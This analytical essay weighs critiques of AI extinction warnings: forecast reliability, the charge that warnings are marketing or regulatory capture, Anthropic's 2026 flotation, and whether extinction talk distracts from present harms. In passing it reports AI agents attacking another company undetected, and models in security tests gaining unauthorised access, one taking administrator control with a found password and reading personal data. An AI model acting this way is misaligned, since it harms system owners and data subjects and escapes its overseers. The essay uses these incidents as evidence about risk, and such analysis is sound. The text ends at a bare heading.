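In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter that the published probabilities of extinction from AI are personal judgments, and that governments shouldn't base policy on them. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting earlier crashes. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid even without a recent impact, because they understand how asteroids move. But nobody has a record of civilisations that built superintelligence, or a tested theory of what it would do.

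Véliz makes a broader case against forecasts in *Prophecy*, her 2026 book about prediction and power from ancient oracles to AI. She told The Irish Times that what people want affects what they predict, and that some warnings might be partly a marketing strategy. She also objects that prophets impose their view of the future on everyone else, whereas people produce the future by what they do. She warns that frightened people may hand power to those who promise them safety. This warning is also a prediction and could be correct, but it has no bearing on whether the danger from AI is real.

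Her best evidence is the spread of the estimates. The table adds figures from other groups and individuals to the ones she cites.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity | By 2200 | 30.5% |
| Superforecasters | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | By 2100 | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
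| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | At least 10%, according to over half of them |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction by AI | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Alexander | Extinction by AI | No date | 20% to 33% |

The researchers' answers come from a survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major conferences. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites this survey to defend the warnings.

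The nine forecasters' 30.5% is 80 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but much of that gap exists because the two groups answered different questions. The superforecasters were estimating the chance of human extinction by 2100, while the nine were estimating the chance of a catastrophe that kills most of humanity, and were looking a century further ahead. A fairer comparison is with the superforecasters' 2.1% for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Any event that kills most people also kills at least a tenth of them, so the superforecasters must have put the chance of the worse event by 2100 at 2.1% or less. The two groups therefore disagree, unless the nine put nearly all the danger after 2100.

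A comparison within one study avoids this problem. The superforecasters' figures come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI specialists in the tournament answered the same question and put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 3%, nearly eight times the superforecasters' estimate. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and hardly changed their estimates.

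The same person may also give different numbers. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. They also quote him as saying in April 2024 that the existential threat was more than 50%. He may have been allowing for colleagues' doubts when he gave the lower figure, but a newspaper reader would see only one of the two.

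Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. But if people are as clueless about the future as she says, it isn't obvious why 0.38% should be a better estimate than 10%. She could point to the superforecasters' record, but they earned it mostly on questions that could be checked within a few months or years, such as who would win an election.

A good record on such questions can't show whether a forecaster is good at estimating tiny risks. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. A forecast of human extinction from AI can be scored only if the extinction doesn't happen, because otherwise nobody would be left to score it. If it doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0.38% gets a penalty of 0.0038², or about 0.000014, and one who said 0.01% gets 0.00000001. These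 scores are practically the same, although the first forecast is 38 times the second.

Bets have the same weakness. Traders who bet on Rubio's nomination will collect or lose their money in 2028, but nobody could collect on extinction. Tyler Cowen, the economist who co-writes Marginal Revolution, asks people who expect doom why they don't bet against the stock market. Shapira discusses this challenge in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. The question is reasonable for people who expect prices to fall long before the end, but those who expect the economy to boom until AI takes over, as it does in *AI 2027*, would only lose money on such a bet.

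Critics also point to past predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* reviews a century of them. After the First World War, writers across the West expected increasingly powerful weapons to destroy civilisation. Fears of nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming followed, and civilisation has survived. The article concedes that people should judge each prediction separately, on its own reasoning.

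That concession is important, because five failures are compatible with substantial risks. If each of those five dangers had carried a 10% chance of ending civilisation, the chance of escaping them all would still have been

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Some of the predictions also prompted action, such as the naval disarmament treaty of the 1920s, so survival doesn't prove that the fears were unfounded. The history gives readers good reason to distrust alarm as evidence in itself, but it isn't a measure of how dangerous AI is.

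These weaknesses count against confident reassurance as much as against confident alarm. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk is 0.4% but gives a 10% chance to the view that it is 30%. Their overall estimate should be

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 3.4%

Someone who is 90% sure of the 0.4% figure and gives the 30% figure a 10% chance of being right would arrive at about 3.4%, more than eight times the figure they started with. Someone 90% sure of the 30% figure would come down only to about 27%. Even a small chance of being wrong can multiply a very low estimate, so a person needs strong reasons to reject the case for the higher figure if they are to stay near 0.4%. The claim that "nobody can know" doesn't provide such a reason.

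The calculation is open to abuse, since anyone could raise the average by announcing an enormous number. The weight a view gets should depend on the reasons for it. Breakthrough Journal likewise urges people to examine the actual routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking figures. Cappelen and colleagues' formula for p(doom) makes some of those assumptions explicit, but it doesn't supply the numbers to put in. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the real counter-argument is about framing, not probabilities. But an official deciding how much to spend on a danger still needs some idea of how likely it is.

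### GPT-5 and what forecasts of ability can settle

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Altman had compared it to an expert with a doctorate in any subject, but many users found it a smaller improvement than they had been led to expect. Gary Marcus, who had long argued that enlarging language models would stop bringing worthwhile gains, thought the model was overhyped. Journalists began to ask whether AI had stopped getting much better, and many people saw the disappointment as a victory for the sceptics.

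People had mistaken one underwhelming release for the end of progress. A year later, Alexander could point to GPT-6 and to an unreleased OpenAI model that he said had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though Josh of Arc reported that it had not solved the full problem. In July, OpenAI's agents had organised an attack on another company, and by the end of September OpenAI was withholding its latest model over safety concerns.

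Alexander also lists predictions that Pinker got wrong. In 2022 they joined a debate over GPT-3's failure to say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could answer the question. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. He has since admitted underestimating the technology, so Alexander has been the better forecaster on this subject.

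Marcus's position is harder to judge, because he claimed that greater size alone would not produce human-level AI, and the systems of 2026 differ from those of 2022 in more than size. Singal describes agents that create and manage other agents, and developers have also changed how they train AI systems. Alexander attributes most of the improvement to more parameters and more training data. The results refute the claim that AI would stop improving, but they don't show that Alexander's explanation is right.

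They also leave the claim about extinction open. To treat Pinker's failed predictions about language models as proof that AI will kill everyone would be the mistake of the headline on Etzioni's 2016 survey in reverse. Someone who puts a 50% chance on the failure of each of Cappelen and colleagues' four safeguards has a p(doom) of about 6%. If the progress of 2026 convinced that person that scientific barriers will certainly fail, and changed nothing else, the result would be

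1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

This doubles the risk, which is a serious change, but the result is still far from the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. The rest of the estimate depends on whether people would ban the research, what goals the systems would have, and whether anyone could detect and disable the dangerous ones.

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence on those last two questions than any benchmark. OpenAI missed its own agents' attack, which is a reason to worry about detection, although Hugging Face did notice it. Researchers could collect more evidence of this kind by recording how often agents break out of their limits, how long it takes people to notice, and whether both figures fall as security improves. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that ordinary controls should keep pace with the systems, while the AI-risk arguments imply that the controls will fall behind.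 Forecasters on both sides could predict these figures for next year, and their predictions could then be scored.

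## The criticism that the warnings are marketing

AI companies tell their customers that the product might kill everyone, which few other industries do. Many critics conclude that the companies give these warnings because it helps them, and call the warnings marketing. Critics use the word for three separate claims, and evidence for one can count against another.

| Claim | What we would expect to see if it were true |
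|---|---|
| Warnings advertise how powerful the products are | The warnings start with the companies and bring in more money than they cost |
| Warnings lead to rules that burden smaller rivals (regulatory capture) | Companies support rules that are hardest on small firms, and fight rules that apply only to the largest |
| Enthusiasts and alarmists share one inflated picture of AI | Both rely on the same claims about what AI can do, and the systems fall short of those claims |

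Only the claim about an inflated picture bears directly on how dangerous AI is. The other two are about motives.

### Fear as an advertisement

The columnist Brian Merchant argued that the warnings serve as advertising in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), within days of the open letter that called for a pause. He wrote that OpenAI gained most from the belief that its product could remake or destroy the world. Frightening customers did not matter, he said in a line that Techdirt quotes, "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises". Techdirt cited as a precedent the journalist Joseph Bernstein's argument that alarm about disinformation on Facebook helped the company sell advertising, because advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything.

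In September 2026, The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* repeated the charge, arguing that warnings excite investors. It found it curious that Anthropic's staff were talking up the technology's destructive power shortly before the company sold shares to the public. It also cited J.P. Meyboom's earlier observation that AI executives often issue ominous warnings and then raise enormous sums. Jacob Coxon had expected this reaction and wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in his resignation thread.

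The companies didn't invent the warnings. O'Connell heard them from people around Nick Bostrom years before former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Altman's 2015 warning came some months before he co-founded OpenAI. But a company can adopt an existing argument because it is useful, even if its founders also believe it.

Meyboom's observation is weak evidence, because AI companies raise money so often that a large investment will follow almost anything they say. A better test would compare them with companies that don't warn about AI risk. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told people not to panic, and the company had no trouble selling chips. Investors evidently don't need warnings of extinction to put money into AI, though the warnings might still make some of them more eager to invest.

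Alex Kantrowitz, the journalist who writes Big Technology, thinks the claim that the warnings are advertising gets the incentives backwards. He grants that a warning might make a product sound too powerful to ignore, but says politicians were using the warnings to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies had to grow fast enough to justify their valuations. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," he wrote. He thinks the whistleblowers have more to gain, from podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though he adds that this doesn't invalidate what they say.

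Richard Seymour gave the critics' best answer in Jacobin, observing that the warnings haven't hurt business. The harms Kantrowitz lists are mostly possibilities, such as a law that slows development, while the company already has the attention of investors who want a share of what they see as the most important technology in history. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise argues that a warning of extinction can serve as a pitch for the technology's extraordinary power.

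Seymour's answer shows that the warnings could be profitable, but not that profit is the reason for them. The warnings have also put developers at greater legal risk. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Years of public warnings make it much easier to argue that the developers knew of the danger.

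Other problems for AI companies are harder to attribute to the warnings. HeadTopics' *Anthropic closes first day at $97.17 after record $1.5 trillion IPO* mentions a possible crackdown by the incoming Democratic Congress and OpenAI's decision to postpone its own flotation (its first sale of shares to the public) until 2027. The warnings may have contributed to both, but Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, points out that the incoming lawmakers had campaigned against data centres and that investors were already nervous about AI companies' debts.

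Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, still denies that AI will exterminate anyone, but thinks the fear that it will may help the movement against big tech. If so, the publicity that he once thought OpenAI wanted is also adding to the company's opponents.

A more plausible version of the claim is that the warnings advertise the company's character. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report, describes AI's enormous risk and potential as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company courts business customers by stressing safety. A bank choosing a chatbot may well prefer the supplier that seems most concerned about the risks.

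One test of this criticism is whether Anthropic keeps its principles when they cost it sales. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, recounts the dispute, which was still in the courts that autumn. The refusal was expensive, but it concerned how customers use AI, so it is only indirect evidence that the company means its warnings about extinction.

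### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who had compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, made the regulatory capture charge in October 2023. He said that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were spreading fear of extinction to get rules that would hold it back. Anybody can download and modify open models, often for free. The same month, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun's own employer, Meta, released open models, so it had an interest too.

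In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made the charge against Anthropic alone. He was responding on X to an essay by the company's co-founder Jack Clark about why people should be somewhat afraid of AI. Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he thought was hurting start-ups.

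One way to check this criticism is to look at how AI companies responded to two Californian bills. The first, SB 1047 in 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which became law. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Amodei cited that exemption for small companies in his reply to Sacks.

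A company that wanted to crush start-ups would have little reason to support such a threshold, and three of the largest companies fought a bill aimed at companies like them. This record counts heavily against Sacks's version of the charge. Ng's version is harder to dismiss, because a law that doesn't apply to start-ups could still hurt them. A start-up may build its product on a large open model from Meta, and Meta might stop releasing that model if a law made Meta liable for whatever other people did with it.

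Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American that executives hint at apocalyptic threats while making toothless voluntary commitments, and that the companies' research reports misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Their argument implies that the companies want weak rules, whereas Sacks thinks they want strong ones. A company might ask for strict rules in one place and resist them in another, but critics can't count the same piece of lobbying as evidence for both views.

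Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026 revived the suspicion of regulatory capture. yomoyomo (2026), a Japanese technology columnist, suspects that the call was meant to keep newcomers out, and thinks the quick agreement of Amodei's rivals looks like a cartel of American companies. A slowdown that bound only the leading companies would let their competitors catch up, but one that barred everyone from building anything more capable than the leaders' current models would protect the leaders' position. The terms of an agreement would therefore be better evidence on whether this is capture than how quickly executives welcomed the idea.

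### One inflated picture

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna argue that hype about AI hides exploitation and power grabs, and they teach general readers to recognise all three. They count predictions of doom as part of the hype, because people who expect AI to bring paradise and people who expect it to cause extinction both assume that it will be immensely powerful.

The science writer Philip Ball agrees in Prospect that the distinction between the two groups is less clear than it seems. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the warnings flatter those men further by implying that only such genius could be so dangerous. He also objects to the term "artificial general intelligence", arguing that companies apply it to tasks they can measure and sell, and leave out things like empathy. He contrasts the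 goal of general intelligence with AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures and succeeds by doing one thing very well.

Ball's description fits Anthropic. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," its founders told prospective shareholders, adding that anything so powerful could do harm as well as good. Their hopes and fears both rest on the premise that AI is that powerful, but the premise could be true. The companies aren't the only ones reporting rapid progress. METR, an independent research organisation, estimated in early November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year before, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Those results make it harder to argue that the progress is just marketing, though the tests don't measure the risk of extinction.

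Some warnings don't depend on AI being highly capable. Heidy Khlaaf, for example, fears its use in nuclear systems, and the less reliable AI is, the more reason she has to fear it.

Timnit Gebru also objects to the way companies talk about their models "going rogue". When a bridge collapses, she says in remarks that yomoyomo quotes, people ask who built such a fragile bridge and whether anyone issued the permits and carried out the inspections, not why the bridge decided to fall. Her point holds even if the alarmists are right about AI's power, because people have more reason to hold a company responsible for a more dangerous product.

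### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic is a good case for testing the charge because it was preparing to sell shares and warning about extinction in the same few months. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Its leaders therefore knew that a share sale might be near when Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay in September.

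In the prospectus, which became public on 26 October, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes the company as saying people had raised this concern "both within our organization" and outside it. Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The risks fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words on them, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

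American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so the disclosure need not be a confession or a boast. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. The Japanese commentator Masayuki Hatta, whom yomoyomo quotes, points out that a disclosure can also protect a company in later lawsuits, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic takes safety seriously. Given Amodei's public warnings, his lawyers could hardly have left out the risk of extinction.

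A sincere company and a cynical one would therefore have written much the same sentence. Suppose a reader is evenly split on whether Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings. The reader thinks the sentence had a 95% chance of appearing if they do and a 90% chance if they don't. After seeing it, the reader should put the chance that they are sincere at

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 51%

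Some of Anthropic's disclosures are awkward for a company that sells itself on safety. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. One used a password it had discovered to take administrator control, and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. These incidents are bad publicity, but the company had little choice about disclosing them.

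Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78. On 19 November they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the sale price and 13% below the opening price. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the company's value at the close at about $1.27 trillion, counting only the shares already issued.

Seymour could reasonably cite this as more evidence that the warnings haven't hurt business. It doesn't show that they helped, because nobody knows how Anthropic would have done if it had kept quiet. The company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, and that alone could explain the demand for its shares. The fall during the day also doesn't show that investors were frightened of extinction, because the whole American market fell that Thursday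 and a scandal at Nvidia had already unsettled investors in AI.

Anthropic's share price is also a bad measure of whether investors believe the warnings. The Business Times observes that shareholders will enjoy their profits if the fears are overblown, and that nothing will matter if the fears are justified. A 10% chance of extinction takes 10% off the expected value of Anthropic's shares, but it does the same to every other investment, so an investor who believes in the danger has no reason to sell Anthropic and buy something else.

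The people warning about AI had different stakes in Anthropic's share sale. Each of the company's seven co-founders was worth more than $20 billion after it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which would still leave each of them with over $4 billion. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, usually too short for an employee's shares to vest, though he may have shares in OpenAI from his earlier job there. He spent the day of the listing at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, calling for a ban on self-improving AI. That week an open letter condemned the sale as a "reckless attempt to amass power". So some of the people giving warnings were campaigning against the sale that the warnings supposedly promoted.

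David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up. Hatta similarly asks why a company that acknowledges the danger keeps building. Anthropic presents the flotation as a step towards reducing the risks, which is convenient for its shareholders whether or not it is correct. Hsu and Hatta's criticism is more serious than the charge of marketing, and it is most damaging if the warnings are true.

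### What a motive can show

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof is about to leak. He would profit from the repair, so she shouldn't put much weight on his word. But his motive isn't evidence that the roof is sound, so ignoring him only leaves her with what she believed before. She needs somebody else to inspect the roof to find out whether it is about to leak.

Amodei's stake is a reason to discount his p(doom), but it isn't evidence that the true figure is near zero. Tests by METR and the attack that Hugging Face discovered on its own systems are closer to independent evidence, since they don't depend on trusting Anthropic. The same discount applies to reassurance from Huang, whose company sells AI chips, and from Sacks, who invests in technology companies. Researchers who neither run nor invest in AI companies also disagree about the risk. Stuart Russell is worried, while Melanie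 Mitchell is unconvinced.

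## The criticism that extinction talk distracts from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is that warnings about extinction, even sincere and correct ones, can do damage by using up attention that people need for present harms. The hypothesis is true only if present harms get less attention than they would have without the talk of extinction, so it isn't enough to show that extinction gets more headlines.

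"Attention" could mean readers' worry, news coverage, legislators' time or funders' money, and any of these can change without the others. For example, a documentary about superintelligence might leave a voter as worried as ever about the software that screens job applications, but lead her senator to cancel a hearing on that software. Researchers could not detect the cancelled hearing by running an experiment on voters, or measure voters' worry by counting hearings.

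### From the pause letter to *Empire of AI*

This criticism predates ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, experts suggested that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing current issues. One scholar said that the wonderful stories in Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk doesn't necessarily lie there.

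This criticism became a public quarrel in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they blamed present harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

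Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell who debated in Toronto) was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The pause letter had also asked about propaganda and lost jobs, so the criticism was stronger as an objection to the letter's emphasis than as a claim that it ignored such problems altogether.

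Nature's editorial that June told people to stop talking about doomsday and explained how such talk was supposed to distract from present harms. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, fear of all-powerful AI encourages nations to race for it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. This fear also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Big bang, low bar*, which criticises the editorial, notes that extinction by AI had by then come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street, where a distraction could do the most damage.

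Swoboda and colleagues reply that each link in this explanation needs evidence. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives were already powerful, and industries such as tobacco have usually played down the dangers of their products. These objections are reasonable, even though one co-author works for the Future of Life Institute. The editorial's explanation lacked support, though it may still be right.

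Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a widely read and critical book about OpenAI, describes in detail harms that don't depend on superintelligence. One chapter follows people in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, who have spent years resisting a proposed Google data centre. Hao wrote that the centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population.

That figure was about a thousand times too large. Hao had taken the residents' water use from a Chilean government document that labelled its numbers as litres when they were cubic metres, each of which is a thousand litres. Hao (2025) gives the corrected calculation for a year:

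5,329,584,000 litres (data centre) ÷ 5,097,946,720 litres (residents) ≈ 1.045

Hao accepts that a quick check would have exposed the mistake. The wrong unit implied that each of the roughly 88,000 residents used about 0.16 litres of water a day for drinking, cooking and washing, which is less than a glass. The correct figure is about 159 litres.

Andy Masley, whom Undark (2025) describes as the head of an effective altruism organisation in Washington, raised the problem. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, Masley (2025) gave an even lower estimate of the centre's water use, about 0.22 times the city's, which would make the original claim 4,500 times too high. Hao's calculation uses the most water Google could draw under its proposal. She chose not to reduce that figure because scientists don't agree on how much to reduce it, and because operators can request more water once a data centre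 is running.

Hao thanked Masley, took full responsibility and sent her publisher a new sentence saying that the centre could use more water than the population of Cerrillos. She also corrected a passage in which she had confused the water AI might withdraw worldwide with the water it might consume. Some withdrawn water returns to its source, so consumption can be much lower than withdrawal.

The corrected figure is still a serious matter for Cerrillos. Critics contrast documented harms with speculation about extinction, but documents can also be badly wrong, and an error in an official source can end up in a popular book. The advantage of a documented harm over a p(doom) is that a sceptical reader can find the document and get the number fixed.

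### The complaint in autumn 2026

The alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic revived the distraction hypothesis. In *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 24 September 2026), Branko Marcetic argued that people were so fixated on hypothetical superintelligent agents that they forgot what flawed AI already does. His main example is an American military analyst who used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely described parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft had already taken off to help intercept the ship when officials discovered the error and called off the operation.

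The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that speculation about runaway AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that does exactly what its owners want. Its example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. The article does not dismiss the danger from future systems, and it calls for governments to nationalise the AI companies.

Other critics think the distraction serves somebody's interests. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* suggests that apocalyptic fantasies help opponents of ordinary regulation. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises an article by Richard Seymour, who thinks unfounded threats divert both regulators and the companies' opponents. He points out that employers can use the prospect of automation to hold down wages long before machines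 can do the work.

Marcetic's own sources count against a strong version of his claim. CNN reported the incident with the Chinese ship on 18 September, ten days after Coxon resigned. The New York Times and Washington Post articles he links to about AI in education date from 15 and 22 September. Large newsrooms were still reporting present harms while extinction was front-page news. Three articles can't show whether newsrooms would have published more such reports in a quieter month, or whether anyone acted on the ones they did publish.

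The incident with the ship also shows how hard it can be to separate present harms from the risk of extinction. Marcetic stresses that a war between the United States and China might become nuclear, so an error by a mediocre present-day chatbot could have contributed to a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face is also hard to classify, because it is both damage AI has already done and the best-known evidence for the fear that AI will escape human control.

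### Three experiments on readers

The best test of the hypothesis looks at readers' worry. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They found all of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

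Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about the existential risks of AI, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in wording wouldn't affect the results.

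The main questions covered capability (how likely AI is to cause a problem, or to be able to cause it), likelihood (whether the problem will occur within ten years) and impact (how much it would matter if it did). The table shows the effect of the existential headlines in scale points.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
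| Capability to cause immediate risks, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. But with 69 tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they applied a stricter standard. Only the two effects on existential risks and the February rise of 0.18 met it.

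The alarming headlines made extinction seem more plausible. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in February they increased it. In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and that the immediate risks were more likely.

One result supports the critics. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed the stricter threshold (adjusted P = 0.051). The larger June study, run partly to check such findings, found a small difference in the opposite direction. The May result was probably a fluke, but it makes the paper's title a little too confident. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically"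 at the expense of present problems.

The experiments have more important limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered Hoes and Gilardi's questions in the same survey, which is very different from living through years of coverage. They could also give every danger a high score, because ratings don't force anyone to choose between dangers. The studies did include some rankings and a petition for responsible AI, which come closer to measuring priorities, but the paper's main test uses the ratings.

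The comparison with the fourth group measures the effect of reading about extinction instead of reading nothing. But if an editor prints an article on extinction instead of one on biased hiring software, readers don't learn what the second article would have taught them. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a frightening headline doesn't displace worries people already have, but weak evidence about worries they never get the chance to form.

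### Searches, laws and grants

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, complained in 2023 that people asserted or denied the distraction hypothesis without looking at any data. He compared attention, policy and funding before and after that spring's warnings.

Grunewald used Google data to estimate how interest in extinction from AI affected searches for 14 topics, which included present harms, AI ethics advocates and organisations, after allowing for general interest in AI. For ten of the 14, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Interest in extinction seemed to increase searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and to reduce searches for copyright and "AI ethics". All four effects were modest. He admits that the calculation probably leaves out other causes, and people search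 for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

His evidence on money is easier to interpret. The Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on present harms. Grants take months to arrange, so some of these decisions may have predated the warnings, but the figures rule out an immediate collapse in funding.

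Grunewald's results on policy were mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is sensible unless those bodies neglect present harms, in which case it is a distraction.

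Later evidence is mostly consistent with Grunewald's. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, then vetoed the main bill on catastrophic risk. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he argued that the bill focused on the largest models and did not address dangers from smaller ones. In news coverage up to October 2024, extinction appeared in only about 7% of articles on AI's harms.

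Arvind Narayanan, one of the best-known critics of the AI-risk arguments, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In his judgement, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's influence on policy since Biden's executive order on AI, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. The concession is notable because he still thinks the extinction arguments are weak.

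None of these data cover September 2026, when the warnings got much more publicity than in 2023. Applying Grunewald's method to that autumn would be more informative, because a larger burst of attention should have a clearer effect on searches and grants.

Grunewald came to think this dispute mattered less than the one over how big the risks are. If the chance of extinction is negligible, any time a legislature spends on it is wasted, even if present harms get no less attention. If the chance that everyone will die within a few decades is above 10%, addressing it is worth losing a few hearings on other subjects. Two people who disagree about the danger could therefore accept the same data on attention and still disagree about whether it shows a problem.

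### Officials and editors

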